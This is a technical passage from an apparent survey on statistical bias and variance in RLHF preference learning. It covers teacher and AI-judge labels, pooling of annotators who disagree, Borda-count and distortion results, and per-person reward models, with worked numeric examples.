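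Suppose a teacher model predicts that A wins with probability q, while humans prefer A with probability p*. Liu, Pan and colleagues show that training a student on q reduces variance, because q has none of the randomness of a sampled win or loss, but adds bias. They define the bias as the extra loss on human labels from fitting q instead of p*. If p* = 0.8 and q = 0.9, a student flexible enough to match q has an extra loss of 0.044 per comparison, and more comparisons labelled by the same teacher do not reduce it.

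For any teacher, the overfitting bound based on Rademacher complexity is no higher with the teacher's probabilities q than with labels sampled from q. To compare q with the original human labels, Liu, Pan and colleagues must also assume that if many teachers were each trained on a fresh set of human labels, their predictions for every comparison would average to p*. Under that assumption, the complexity is also no higher with q than with the human labels. *Rethinking Soft Labels for Knowledge Distillation* (2021) had already split the effect into bias and variance, but according to Liu, Pan and colleagues, it assumed the reduction in variance and checked it experimentally.

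Even if the assumption holds, it helps less than it seems to, because a developer normally has only one teacher. The earlier reward model with a single weight θ, fitted to 1,000 binary labels with p* = 0.8, had a typical error in θ of 0.079. Suppose this model becomes the teacher and labels a million new comparisons. The new labels contain no sampling noise, but they all share the teacher's error, so a student with the same single weight will learn exactly the teacher's θ. The complexity result treats labels on different comparisons as independent, and labels from a single teacher are not. Distillation can still help if the teacher encodes knowledge that the student lacks, for example because it is a much larger model.

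The assumption is also doubtful. Developers often deliberately pull predictions towards one half to reduce variance, by stopping training early or penalising large weights. Retraining the teacher on new labels would pull them in the same direction again. Liu, Pan and colleagues acknowledge that teachers are generally biased towards the labels they were trained on. In the extreme case, a teacher that has memorised its training labels returns them unchanged, so the variance is no lower than before. The paper's experiments, described earlier, do not test the assumption.

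Comparisons with human judgements suggest that language-model judges are biased. *DSArena* (2026) compared human and model judgements on 500 pairs of data-analysis reports. People chose the report with more pages 68.9% of the time, while three language models did so 57.6% of the time on average. Replacing the human votes with the models' votes changed the ranking of the systems that wrote the reports. Other studies have found that language models favour longer answers too much, so a developer can't safely assume the direction of the bias.

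### Training judges to predict how people divide

One response is to train the judge to predict p* instead of a winner. Li and colleagues did this with two open models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B. In one version, the model learned to state the average of ten votes on each of 5,000 comparisons. In the other, it saw a single vote on each of 50,000 comparisons and learned by reinforcement. If it stated a probability p and the vote was y, its reward was 1 − (p − y)². Averaged over voters, this equals

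1 − (p − p*)² − p*(1 − p*),

so the model does best by stating p*, even though it only ever sees single votes.

Li and colleagues measured the squared difference between the stated probability and the share of ten votes on 1,000 other comparisons. They also checked how often the judge gave the same verdict when they swapped the order of the responses.

| Judge | Gemma, squared error | Gemma, same verdict | Qwen, squared error | Qwen, same verdict |
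|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, states a probability | 0.126 | 73% | 0.182 | 50% |
| Untrained, with temperature scaling | 0.084 | 80% | 0.117 | 65% |
| Trained on averages of ten votes | 0.097 | 84% | 0.114 | 83% |
| Trained on single votes | 0.076 | 89% | 0.089 | 90% |

Training on single votes worked best for both models. This fits the earlier advice to use a fixed number of labels on new comparisons. However, the two versions also used different training methods, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of how the votes were spread. For Gemma, temperature scaling alone was more accurate than training on averaged votes.

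The remaining errors are large, since a squared error of 0.076 corresponds to a typical error of 28 percentage points. Noise in the ten-vote shares used as the reference accounts for at most 0.025 of the squared error, which leaves at least 0.051. The variance of one vote is at most 0.25, so the average of five random votes would have a squared error of at most 0.05. Five votes from the target population would therefore estimate p* at least as well as the best of these judges. A judge costs much less per comparison, but its errors may repeat across similar comparisons, in which case a larger dataset won't remove them.

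A more basic problem with the target is that the votes came from a model rather than people. Li and colleagues generated them with Gemini-2.5-Flash, which they instructed to play randomly chosen personas. The table shows that a small model can learn the probabilities of a simulated population, but not how closely that population resembles a real one. They also tested the judges on 1,000 comparisons that three people had each labelled. The Gemma judge trained on single votes agreed with the human majority 73% of the time, compared with 66% for GPT-4. This is encouraging, but agreement with a majority is weak evidence about whether a stated probability of 70% should have been 90%.

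### Correcting a model's labels with human ones

A developer who has some human labels can estimate the judge's bias and subtract it. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, do this for DPO. They have an AI judge label N comparisons, and also have it label n comparisons that already have human labels. Write ẑ for the AI's label and z for the human one. Because the loss is linear in the label, their corrected loss simplifies to

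(1/N) Σ [log(1 + e^Δ) − ẑΔ] + (1/n) Σ (ẑ − z)Δ.

The first sum covers the N comparisons and the second covers the n comparisons with both labels. If the two sets contain similar comparisons, the terms with ẑ cancel on average and the human labels determine the target, however biased the judge is. If the sets differ, Xia and colleagues reweight the second one. Simply mixing human and judge labels doesn't remove the judge's bias. When 80% of labels come from a judge with a bias of 0.05, the mixture has a bias of 0.04.

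The correction also brings back the noise of the human labels. Xia and colleagues prove an error bound that shrinks as the two kinds of label disagree less often, but disagreement among people limits how far it can shrink. When p* = 0.8, even a judge that always picks the more popular response disagrees with a randomly chosen person 20% of the time.

Under the earlier large-sample approximation for a reward model's last layer, if some θ reproduces p* exactly, the corrected fit is never more precise than a fit to the n human labels alone, because the second sum contains all of their noise plus any variation in the judge's errors. The AI labels are therefore useful mainly when there are too few human labels for that approximation to hold, or when no reward model in the family can match p*. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) similarly notes that when developers use judges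 to test models, correcting the judge doesn't always give a lower variance than using the human labels alone, and it removes the bias only if the judge behaves the same way on both sets of examples.

In the experiments by Xia and colleagues, corrected training beat training on a mixture of labels and came close to training on clean labels throughout. The conditions favoured a correction because the researchers had built a known bias into each judge, such as a preference for longer summaries, and the "human" labels for summaries and dialogue came from another language model.

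In *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025) use a model's predictions to reduce variance without adopting its bias. They train a flexible auxiliary model to predict people's choices. For each comparison with a human label, they take the ordinary loss and subtract the loss expected under the auxiliary model's predictions. They then add back this expected loss, averaged over new pairs of responses to the same prompts. If the new responses come from the same policy as the labelled ones, the subtraction and the addition cancel on average, even when the auxiliary model is wrong.

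A good auxiliary model helps by reducing L, the term introduced earlier for the mismatch between the reward model and people's preferences. Only more comparisons can average out this mismatch, and the auxiliary model supplies them without new human labels. This removes the part of L that varies between pairs of responses to the same prompt. The label noise V remains because it comes from the human labels.

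Ye and colleagues prove that their method lowers the variance when the reward model is misspecified and the auxiliary model is accurate enough. If the reward model can represent people's preferences exactly, L is zero and the method has no advantage in large samples. The method also does not reduce misspecification. Their formula for the policy's expected shortfall has a variance term, which the method lowers, and a term for the best that the chosen reward model can achieve, which is the same as in ordinary training.

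In theory the gain can be tiny. For the careful and careless annotators described earlier, L was about 0.0003 and V about 0.19, so removing L would cut the variance by less than 0.2%. A reward model that misses important features of the text would have a larger L. Ye and colleagues found modest gains in experiments on summarisation but large ones on a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, where GPT-4o-mini preferred their model's answers to those of ordinary DPO 77–81% of the time.

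The auxiliary model may have produced those wins mostly by making up for poor training, rather than by lowering variance. In a simulation where the reward model was correct and the theory predicts no difference, the method still beat DPO. Ye and colleagues suspect that DPO had fitted the preference probabilities poorly there, and the same may have happened with the dialogue data.

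## The bias from pooling people who disagree

The biases in the previous section came from labels that are wrong on average for p*. Pooled labels from randomly drawn people don't have that fault, but the rewards fitted to them can still differ from the average reward. In an earlier example, the fitted reward difference was 0.41, while the average was 0.67. When some people care much more than others, the fit can even give a higher score to the response with the lower average reward.

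Suppose 30% of people strongly prefer response A, with a reward difference of Δ = +5, and the other 70% mildly prefer B, with Δ = −1. The average reward difference is 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.8, in favour of A. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people in the first group choose A with probability 0.993 and people in the second with probability 0.269, so

p* = 0.3 × 0.993 + 0.7 × 0.269 = 0.486.

The fitted reward difference is log(0.486/0.514), or about −0.06, which puts B ahead.

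Collecting more labels makes this error more likely. With 100 labels, sampling noise gives the fit a 39% chance of ranking A first, but with 10,000 labels the chance falls to 0.3%. At β = 0.1, training a policy on the average reward would multiply the odds of A over B by about 3,000, while training it on the pooled fit would multiply them by 0.58.

How strongly the minority prefers A hardly affects p*. If their Δ were +50, the average would rise to 14.3, but p* would rise only to 0.488, because nobody can choose A with a probability above 1. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) uses nearly the same numbers to show that the loss in average reward from following the pooled fit has no upper limit.

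In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would slightly rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The others may be unable to afford college without that information, but pooled feedback would train the chatbot to leave it out.

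### The Jensen gap

Write Δ̄ for the average of people's reward differences. The Jensen gap is the difference between the average of σ(Δ) over people and σ of the average:

J = E[σ(Δ)] − σ(Δ̄) = p* − σ(Δ̄).

In the example, σ(0.8) is 0.690, so the gap is 0.486 − 0.690 = −0.204. It would be zero if everyone had the same Δ, or if σ were a straight line.

If everyone prefers the same response, the gap shrinks the fitted difference but can't reverse it. σ is concave for positive Δ, so by Jensen's inequality its average is at most σ(Δ̄). That average is also above one half, so the fitted difference lies between 0 and Δ̄. For example, if half the people have Δ = 0.5 and half have Δ = 5, the average difference is 2.75 but the fitted difference is 1.44. When everyone prefers B, the same holds with the signs reversed.

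This shrinkage can still change a ranking of three or more responses. Suppose everyone's reward for response X is 1.5 higher than for a baseline response, while the reward for response Y is 0.5 higher than the baseline for half the people and 5 higher for the rest. If the dataset compares X and Y only with the baseline, X gets a score of 1.50 and Y gets 1.44, so X ranks above Y even though Y's average reward is 1.25 higher.

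Taylor's theorem gives a limit on the size of the gap. For each person,

σ(Δ) = σ(Δ̄) + σ′(Δ̄)(Δ − Δ̄) + ½σ″(ξ)(Δ − Δ̄)²,

where ξ is some point between Δ and Δ̄. Averaging over people removes the middle term, because deviations from the mean average to zero. The second derivative is σ″ = σ(1 − σ)(1 − 2σ), which never exceeds 1/(6√3) in size, so

|J| ≤ Var(Δ)/(12√3) ≈ 0.048 Var(Δ).

If people's reward differences have a standard deviation of 0.5, p* is therefore within about 0.012 of σ(Δ̄). In the first example, the variance is 0.3 × 0.7 × 6² = 7.56, so the bound is 0.364, which is well above the true gap.

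Replacing the unknown ξ with Δ̄ turns the limit into an estimate:

p* ≈ σ(Δ̄) + ½σ″(Δ̄) Var(Δ).

Since σ″(Δ̄) has the opposite sign to Δ̄, the estimate implies that a little disagreement always pulls p* towards one half. It works well when people differ slightly and badly when they differ a lot:

| People's reward differences | Δ̄ | Var(Δ) | σ(Δ̄) | Estimated p* | True p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
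| 1.3 (50%), 0.3 (50%) | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.690 | 0.680 | 0.680 |
| 2.20 (50%), −0.85 (50%) | 0.67 | 2.32 | 0.663 | 0.578 | 0.600 |
| 5 (30%), −1 (70%) | 0.80 | 7.56 | 0.690 | 0.383 | 0.486 |

In the last row the estimate overcorrects, predicting a clear majority for B when the vote is almost even. The estimate replaces σ with a parabola that matches σ near Δ = 0.8 but falls below it for both groups. At Δ = 5 the parabola gives 0.87 instead of 0.99, and at Δ = −1 it gives 0.17 instead of 0.27.

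### What the pooled fit converges to

With many responses to a prompt, the fit has to summarise all the pairwise probabilities with one score per response. The resulting order follows an old voting rule. A response's Borda count is its average chance of being preferred to an alternative drawn from the dataset:

B(y) = E_z[p*(y, z)],

where p*(y, z) is the population preference probability for response y over response z. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model trained on pooled labels ranks responses by Borda count. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, adapt the result to DPO, where the Borda count orders responses by how much the policy raises their probability relative to the reference model.

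The proof is short if every response has its own free score r, both responses in each pair come independently from the same distribution, and data are unlimited. At the minimum, the slope of the loss with respect to each score is zero, which gives

E_z[σ(r(y) − r(z))] = B(y).

The left side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. Halpern and colleagues trace this equation to a 1929 paper by Zermelo. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) point out in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that the equation also applies to leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, which rank language models by fitting one Bradley-Terry model to many users' votes.

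When people always choose the response they value more, the chance that a person prefers a response to a random alternative is the response's percentile in that person's ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda count is then the average of these percentiles, so it doesn't reflect how much more people value one response than another. Moving a response from tenth place to ninth in someone's ranking counts as much as moving it from second to first, even if the two steps differ greatly in reward.

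The Borda count also depends on which alternatives are in the dataset, and the average reward does not. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of people:

| Response | Reward for the first type | Reward for the second type | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |

Response 2 has the highest average. It beats response 1 only 50.2% of the time, but response 1 beats response 3 57% of the time, while response 2 beats it only 52% of the time. If responses 1 and 2 are sampled equally often, response 2 has the highest Borda count as long as response 3 makes up less than about 3.7% of the sample. Above that, response 1 overtakes it. The top-ranked response changes even though nobody's preferences have, and no amount of data would reverse this.

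Language models often produce the same answer in several wordings, so this dependence is hard to avoid. If a model often rephrased response 3, the extra copies could determine which of the other two responses ranks higher. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight in the loss to responses that are similar to many others. It requires a measure of how similar two responses are, and the ranking then depends on that measure.

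Borda counts can favour responses that few people love. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, a third of people want long summaries, a third want short ones, and a third mildly prefer a medium length. The average reward is 1.33 for long and short summaries and 1 for medium ones. Yet the medium summary has the highest Borda count, because it beats each of the others 50.3% of the time.

Training only the last layer of a reward model gives the scores fewer degrees of freedom, but people with strong preferences still lose influence. Aouad and colleagues prove that with Gaussian features, the pooled fit points in the direction of a weighted average of people's own weight vectors θ. Each person's vector is weighted by the average variance of their choices, so people who choose less consistently count for more.

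For example, somebody whose reward differences have a standard deviation of 5 gets 0.36 times the weight of somebody with a standard deviation of 1. Since their θ is five times as long, they have 1.8 times the influence on the fit, compared with five times the influence on the average reward. Under Aouad and colleagues' formula, this influence levels off at about 1.9 times as preferences get stronger, which contradicts their claim that people with extremely strong preferences end up ignored. The influence is still low enough that if 30% of people have θ = 5 on some feature and 70% have θ = −1, the fitted θ is negative even though the average is positive.

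### How much this matters in real data

A reversal on a single comparison requires some people to have much stronger preferences than others. If preferences differed only in direction, the average reward and p* would always favour the same response. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people judged comparisons twice and made the same choice 68% of the time. If all their preferences were equally strong, Δ would be about ±1.4 for each person. With 75% of such people favouring A, the average Δ would be 0.69 and the pooled fit would give 0.62, which is a small error. But the same 68% could also come from a mixture of people who are certain and people who barely care, and then the error could be large.

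Shirali and colleagues looked for the effect in 1,519 questions, each with at least three answer options, from 19 Pew Research Center opinion surveys. They grouped respondents by political leaning and estimated each group's rewards from the share of the group that chose each option, assuming that people choose an option with probability proportional to e^reward. They then calculated Borda counts, first sampling all options equally often as alternatives and then changing the sampling.

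Some change in the sampling altered the Borda ranking for 306 questions (20%) and the top option for 136. For half of those 306 questions, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability between options was enough to change the ranking. One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. With equal sampling, "not too likely" had the highest Borda count, although it was the second or third choice of each group. "Not at all likely" had the highest average reward.

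The 306 questions show how sensitive the Borda count is to sampling, not how often it disagreed with the average reward. Shirali and colleagues report that the two rankings agreed for most questions, possibly because the groups often gave similar answers. The method may also understate disagreement, since it assumes that everyone with the same political leaning has the same rewards and attributes all remaining differences to chance. Answering a survey question about one's own plans also differs from judging which chatbot response is better.

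In an experiment closer to RLHF, Shirali and colleagues relabelled about 160,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of chatbot conversations. They simulated three types of annotators, one each preferring long, short and medium-length text. A reward model based on Llama-3-8B and trained on the pooled labels ranked 89.6% of test pairs in the same order as the average reward. A method that used labels from all three types reached 93.9%, so pooling may account for about four of the pooled model's roughly ten percentage points of error. With DPO the figures were 67.4% and 71.7%, which suggests that most of its errors had other causes.

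People can also disagree because they follow different instructions. Annotators for HH-RLHF judged some comparisons by helpfulness and others by harmlessness, and developers often train on both together. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers. The model trained only on harmlessness labels scored the harmful response higher in 3.7% of pairs, the one trained only on helpfulness labels in 52.4%, and the one trained on both in 25.1%. Pooling the labels therefore produced a compromise that nobody had explicitly chosen. The experiment doesn't show whether averaging the two rewards would have produced a better compromise.

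### Why anonymous choices can't reveal the average reward

No other way of analysing the same labels can reliably correct the error. A random person chooses A with probability 0.486 both in the first population, with its 30% at +5 and 70% at −1, and in a second population where everybody has Δ = −0.055. If each label comes from a different random person, datasets from the two populations are statistically indistinguishable at any size, even with many labels per comparison. Yet the average reward favours A in the first population and B in the second, so a method that uses only these labels can't reliably rank the responses correctly in both.

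Shirali and colleagues prove a stronger version. Any population can be changed so that only one person in a hundred still has a preference, but each of these people cares a hundred times as much. The average rewards stay the same, while p* for every comparison is now within 0.005 of one half. Replacing one hundred with larger numbers brings the labels as close as you like to coin flips. Every possible ranking by average reward is therefore compatible with labels that look almost random. No method can beat chance on all such populations with a number of labels that depends only on the average rewards.

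The bias arises because the link function σ is nonlinear. Halpern and colleagues note that anonymous votes could identify the average reward only if the link were linear.

The second-order estimate of the Jensen gap requires the variance of Δ between people. Shirali and colleagues prove that methods that minimise a loss summed over anonymous labels can't consistently estimate that variance. To estimate it, developers need more information, such as which labels came from the same person or how long each choice took, or assumptions about how people differ.

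One such assumption is that, for every comparison, people's reward differences are spread symmetrically around their average. If the average is zero, p* is one half, and raising everybody's Δ by the same amount raises p*. The majority therefore always prefers the response with the higher average reward. The pooled fit can still get the ranking wrong, as it did with responses X and Y above, where the disagreement was symmetric.

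Aouad and colleagues therefore replace the cross-entropy loss with one that only counts how many labels the reward model contradicts. Under symmetry, and with a linear reward model, they prove that this "sign estimator" converges to the direction of the average θ. The method removes a bias but has higher variance. Its error shrinks as n^(−1/3), whereas the sampling error of a logistic regression shrinks as n^(−1/2), so halving the error takes eight times as much data instead of four.

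In a simulation with artificial annotators modelled on real users, the standard fit disagreed with the population's average preferences on 12% of comparisons, and the sign estimator disagreed on 8%. This is encouraging because the simulation did not impose symmetry. But the sign estimator follows majorities, so it would also rank B first in the 30–70 example.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the standard fit gives the right order under a different assumption. If people always choose the response they value more, the pooled ranking matches the ranking by average reward when people's deviations from the average are independent between responses and have the same distribution for each response, apart from some unusual distributions. This assumption rules out some responses being more controversial than others, which causes the problems in the examples above.

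Another method from the same paper, distributional preference learning, estimates a range of rewards for each response from anonymous labels. One version assumes that each response's rewards are normally distributed and independent of other responses' rewards. On HH-RLHF, differences between responses explained 89% of the estimated variance in reward when the method used only helpfulness labels, 77% with only harmlessness labels and 53% with both. The method thus detected that the combined labels mixed different criteria. But given the impossibility results, the estimated ranges depend on the assumed distribution as well as on the data.

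### How much average reward can be lost

A method that can't find the best response might still find a good one. Gölz and colleagues measure the worst case with distortion, a quantity borrowed from voting theory. Distortion is the highest average reward any policy could achieve divided by the average reward the method achieves, for the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 2 means that the method can lose half the achievable reward.

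A ratio needs a scale with a zero, so Gölz and colleagues assume that each person's value u for a response lies between 0 and 1. People choose A over B with probability σ(c(u_A − u_B)), which makes c the largest reward difference anyone can have. If each person gives only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

(c/2) × (1 + e^(−c)) / (1 − e^(−c)).

For c = 5, the bound is 2.5 × 1.0067/0.9933 = 2.53, so on some populations no method can guarantee more than about 40% of the achievable average reward, even with unlimited data. For c = 1, the bound is only 1.08, because people who choose less consistently reveal more about how strong their preferences are.

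A simple population comes close to the bound. Suppose there are 100 responses and c = 5. About 20% of people value one special response at 1 and the others at 0. The remaining 80% value the special response at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. The special response has an average value of 0.20, compared with 0.08 for each of the others. If the first group is 19.9% of the population, every comparison splits 50–50, so the labels can't be used to identify the special response. A method that picks blindly gets an average value of 0.081, and the distortion is about 2.4. Using more responses and a value smaller than 0.1 raises the distortion to 2.53.

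Standard methods can do worse than this minimum. For large c, the minimum is about c/2, but choosing the response with the highest Borda count has a distortion of at least about c. If the policy must stay close to a reference model, the worst-case distortion of RLHF and DPO grows exponentially with c, and it has no limit if the two responses in a pair are not sampled independently. Nash learning from human feedback keeps the distortion at about c/2 in all these settings. It trains a policy whose responses people would prefer at least half the time to those of any rival policy, rather than fitting a reward.

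These are worst cases, and Gölz and colleagues don't estimate how often real populations resemble them. The results are evidence that p* can leave out a lot of information, but weaker evidence that a typical reward model loses most of the achievable reward.

### Whether the average reward is the right target

All of this counts as bias only if the target is the average reward. If a developer wants to predict how a random person would choose, the target is p*, and the pooled fit has no Jensen gap to correct. In the first example, 70% of people prefer B, and many would say B should win.

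A developer could instead target the ranking given by a voting rule. If that rule is the Borda count, the pooled fit gives the ranking, but the developer should choose the alternatives deliberately. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count favours widely acceptable responses over polarising ones. Critics see this as a bias towards blandness.

Another option is the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many pairwise majority contests they win. Taking majority votes before fitting leads to this ranking, so it may be the right step for this purpose, even though it inflates reward differences relative to p*. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, recommend taking majority votes when comparisons have several labels. They also argue that RLHF already respects majorities in practice, because most comparisons have one label, and in that case a response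 that wins all its comparisons in the data comes first in the fitted ranking.

That guarantee applies to the recorded labels, and one person's label is a poor guide to what most people prefer. If 60% of people prefer a response to each of nine alternatives, and a different person judges each pair, the response will win all nine comparisons only 1% of the time.

Shirali and colleagues give a formal argument for using the average reward. Comparisons reveal a person's rewards only up to an added constant. A rule that combines people's rewards for each response separately should therefore give the same ranking whatever these constants are. Under mild conditions, only weighted sums have this property, which rules out maximising the reward of the worst-off person, for example. Equal weights are the natural choice. The argument doesn't apply to the Borda count, because a response's Borda count also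 depends on people's rewards for the alternatives.

The argument does not settle whether one person's reward of 5 means the same as another's. With two responses, rescaling everyone's rewards to run from 0 to 1 would change the average in the first example from +0.8 to −0.4, so B would win. The Bradley-Terry model also measures strength by consistency, so someone who always chooses the same response has an infinite Δ, and one such person would outweigh everyone else. Even 1% of people with Δ = +100 would outweigh 99% with Δ = −1, and no realistic number of repeated questions would be enough to distinguish a Δ of 100 from one of 20. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous".

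Some developers may care about how reward is distributed as well as how much there is. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Both have the same average, but a rule that multiplies people's rewards would rank the first higher. One anonymous comparison per person isn't enough to apply this kind of rule either, because indifference and disagreement can produce the same data.

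In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) object to choosing a single best response at all. They recruited 20 people in Malaysia and had three of them judge each of 107 prompts, marking each of three responses as acceptable or not. For 79% of prompts, at least two responses were acceptable to a majority. They argue that several answers can be valid within different cultural or historical frames. For instance, Malaysia's independence can be dated to 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

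The 79% is weak evidence for that explanation. Participants accepted 65% of the responses they saw, and if they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support. The study does show that people often find several answers acceptable when they can mark more than one, and a forced choice between two responses can't record this.

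## Using information about who gave each label

A 60–40 vote can come from people who barely care or from two groups with firm opposing views, and a developer can distinguish these cases only with records of who gave each label. The developer may know only that two labels came from the same person, may have one label from every type of annotator, or may have enough labels from each person to fit a separate reward for each.

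### Two labels from one person

Suppose a random person judges the same comparison twice, and the two answers are independent given that person's Δ. Write P(AA) for the chance that they choose A both times and P(AB) for the chance that they choose A and then B. Averaging over people gives

P(AA) = E[σ(Δ)²]

P(AB) = E[σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ))].

The two add up to E[σ(Δ)], which is p*. The variance of people's personal probabilities is therefore P(AA) − p*². To turn this into a variance of reward differences, Shirali and colleagues treat σ as a straight line near the average reward difference Δ̄:

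Var(Δ) ≈ (P(AA) − p*²) / σ′(Δ̄)².

In the earlier population, where half the people choose A with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.3, P(AA) is 0.45 and P(AB) is 0.15. The variance of the probabilities is 0.45 − 0.36 = 0.09. Dividing by the squared slope gives an estimate of 1.80 for the variance of Δ. The true value is 2.32. The estimate is too low because σ flattens out for people with strong preferences.

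This method needs only pairs of labels from the same person, on any two comparisons, so nobody has to answer the same question twice. Shirali and colleagues train a model to predict the probability that one person prefers the first response in both comparisons, then enter the same comparison as both inputs. This last step is an extrapolation if the data contain no true repeats. Asking people to repeat comparisons avoids the extrapolation, but the variance estimate will be too large if they remember their first answers.

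If labels from the same person aren't linked, minimising a loss can't recover the spread, because the average loss then depends only on p*. Even with the link, the spread is hard to measure on one comparison. If 100 people answered twice, the estimate of 0.09 would have a typical error of about 0.023. Saravanan and colleagues also show that the obvious estimator, which subtracts the squared share of A labels from the share of AA pairs, is too low on average. If the share of A comes from ten separate labels, the bias is −0.024, more than a quarter of the spread itself. They give a simple correction.

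### Correcting the DPO likelihood

Ordinary DPO predicts that a random person prefers A with probability σ(Δ), where Δ is the reward difference implied by the policy. Shirali and colleagues add the second-order term for disagreement:

σ(Δ) + (α/2) σ″(Δ) V.

V is the estimated variance of people's reward differences, and α sets the strength of the correction. In theory, α should be 1, and setting it to 0 gives ordinary DPO.

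For the same population, the true average Δ is 0.67. Training on pooled labels gives 0.41, and the corrected fit gives 0.70. The corrected fit is this close because two errors nearly cancel. The estimate of V is too low, and the formula would overcorrect if it used the true variance.

On a single comparison, the correction can't fix a wrong ranking. Because σ″ is zero at Δ = 0, the corrected curve still passes through one half there, and the fit stays on the side the majority prefers. For example, when 30% of people have Δ = +5 and 70% have Δ = −1, the average Δ favours A by 0.8, but the correction moves the fit from −0.06 to −0.10, slightly further in the wrong direction.

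It can fix rankings that depend on several comparisons. In the earlier example where people compared responses X and Y only with a baseline, pooling gave Y a score of 1.44 and ranked it below X, which scored 1.50. The correction raises Y's score to about 1.88, still short of the true 2.75 but enough to put it first. (The formula has spurious solutions at extreme values of Δ, so these figures assume that training starts from the pooled fit.)

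Shirali and colleagues tested the correction in a simulation with 40 possible responses arranged in a circle and three equally common types of people. The average reward was highest for responses about ten steps to either side of the middle one, but ordinary DPO favoured the middle. With α = 1, the corrected policy favoured the responses with the highest average reward, and larger values of α brought it closer to the optimal policy. Values above 1 may have helped partly because V was underestimated.

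### One label from every type

With more information, the bias can disappear completely. Suppose the population consists of K equally common types, and one person of each type labels every comparison. Since σ(Δ)/σ(−Δ) = e^Δ, the odds that a unanimous vote goes to A rather than B are the product of the types' individual odds:

P(all choose A) / P(all choose B) = e^(Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_K).

The exponent is K times the average reward difference. Shirali and colleagues therefore propose a loss of −log σ(KΔ) when everybody chooses A, −log σ(−KΔ) when everybody chooses B, and zero when they disagree. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this loss gives a consistent estimate of the average reward difference.

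If three types have Δ = 5, −1 and −1, all three choose A with probability 0.0718 and all three choose B with probability 0.0036, so they agree in 7.5% of cases. In those cases, the odds of A over B are 20.1, or e³, which recovers the Δs' sum of 3 and average of 1. Pooling all the labels would give a Δ of only 0.04, and a majority vote of the three would favour B 54% of the time.

The drawback is that 92.5% of the votes are unused. Shirali and colleagues prove that no direct loss can also learn from divided votes when there are more than three equally common types. A direct loss scores a comparison using only the votes and the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give the two responses.

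The proof uses the slope of the loss for each pattern of votes. The estimate is consistent only if these slopes, weighted by how often each pattern occurs, sum to zero at the true average in every possible population. When all types but one are almost certain of their choice, this condition fixes the ratio between the slopes of two patterns that differ in one vote. When two types are undecided, the condition is compatible with those ratios only if the slopes for divided votes are all zero. The argument requires at least four types because two must stay on opposite sides while the other two vary.

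Removing the bias this way can cost a great deal of variance. When every type is close to indifferent, the cost relative to fitting each type's Δ separately and averaging the results is:

| Number of types | Share of votes that are unanimous | Variance relative to separate fits |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 1.3 times |
| 5 | 6.3% | 3.2 times |
| 10 | 0.2% | 51 times |

The earlier test with Llama-3-8B used this loss, and labels from all three simulated types raised agreement with the average reward by about four percentage points. The test measured only this benefit, because Shirali and colleagues drew new labels for each comparison until all three types agreed, so the training set never shrank. With types at 5, −1 and −1, that would take about 40 labels per comparison on average. The experiment is good evidence that unanimous votes remove bias, but it provides little evidence on whether the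 method would perform better with a fixed number of labels.

The theorem still allows an indirect method, which Shirali and colleagues recommend as more practical. A developer can fit a separate reward for each type using all of that type's labels, average the rewards, use the average to relabel the comparisons, and then train a policy on them in the ordinary way.

### A reward for each person

The same idea works without predefined types if each person has given enough labels. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a trade-off in which a single reward is biased for people who differ from the average, while separate rewards have higher variance because each is fitted to less data.

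In the population with probabilities 0.9 and 0.3, predicting 0.6 for everybody gives a mean squared error of 0.09, the variance of the personal probabilities. A separate reward with d weights, fitted to T labels from one person, has an error of about 0.15 × d/T, where 0.15 is the average variance of one person's label. The separate reward is more accurate once T exceeds about 1.7d. With the 4,096 weights of a typical last layer, each person would have to label about 6,800 comparisons.

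Park and colleagues reduce this burden by assuming that people care about the same few qualities but weigh them differently. Everyone's labels train a shared representation that compresses each response into k numbers, and each person has only k weights of their own. With k = 8, the break-even point in the example falls to about 13 labels per person, if the representation is already accurate.

Their guarantee has one term for each part of the problem. If N people label T comparisons each, the squared radius of the confidence set around the fitted rewards is, up to constants, about

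kC/(NT) + (k + log N)/T.

C measures how rich the class of possible rewards is. The first term includes the error from learning the representation, which labels from all N people help reduce. The second term is the error from learning a person's own weights, which only that person's labels can reduce. For the representation to benefit fully from everyone's data, people's weights must vary in all k directions. If nobody cared about humour, for example, a model couldn't learn from the labels how to represent it.

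The guarantee is more useful for showing these rates than for planning a dataset, because the rates leave out constants that can be large. If reward differences can be as large as 5, one of these constants is about 23,000. The choice of k also matters, since the bias returns if the representation is too small to capture some of the ways people differ.

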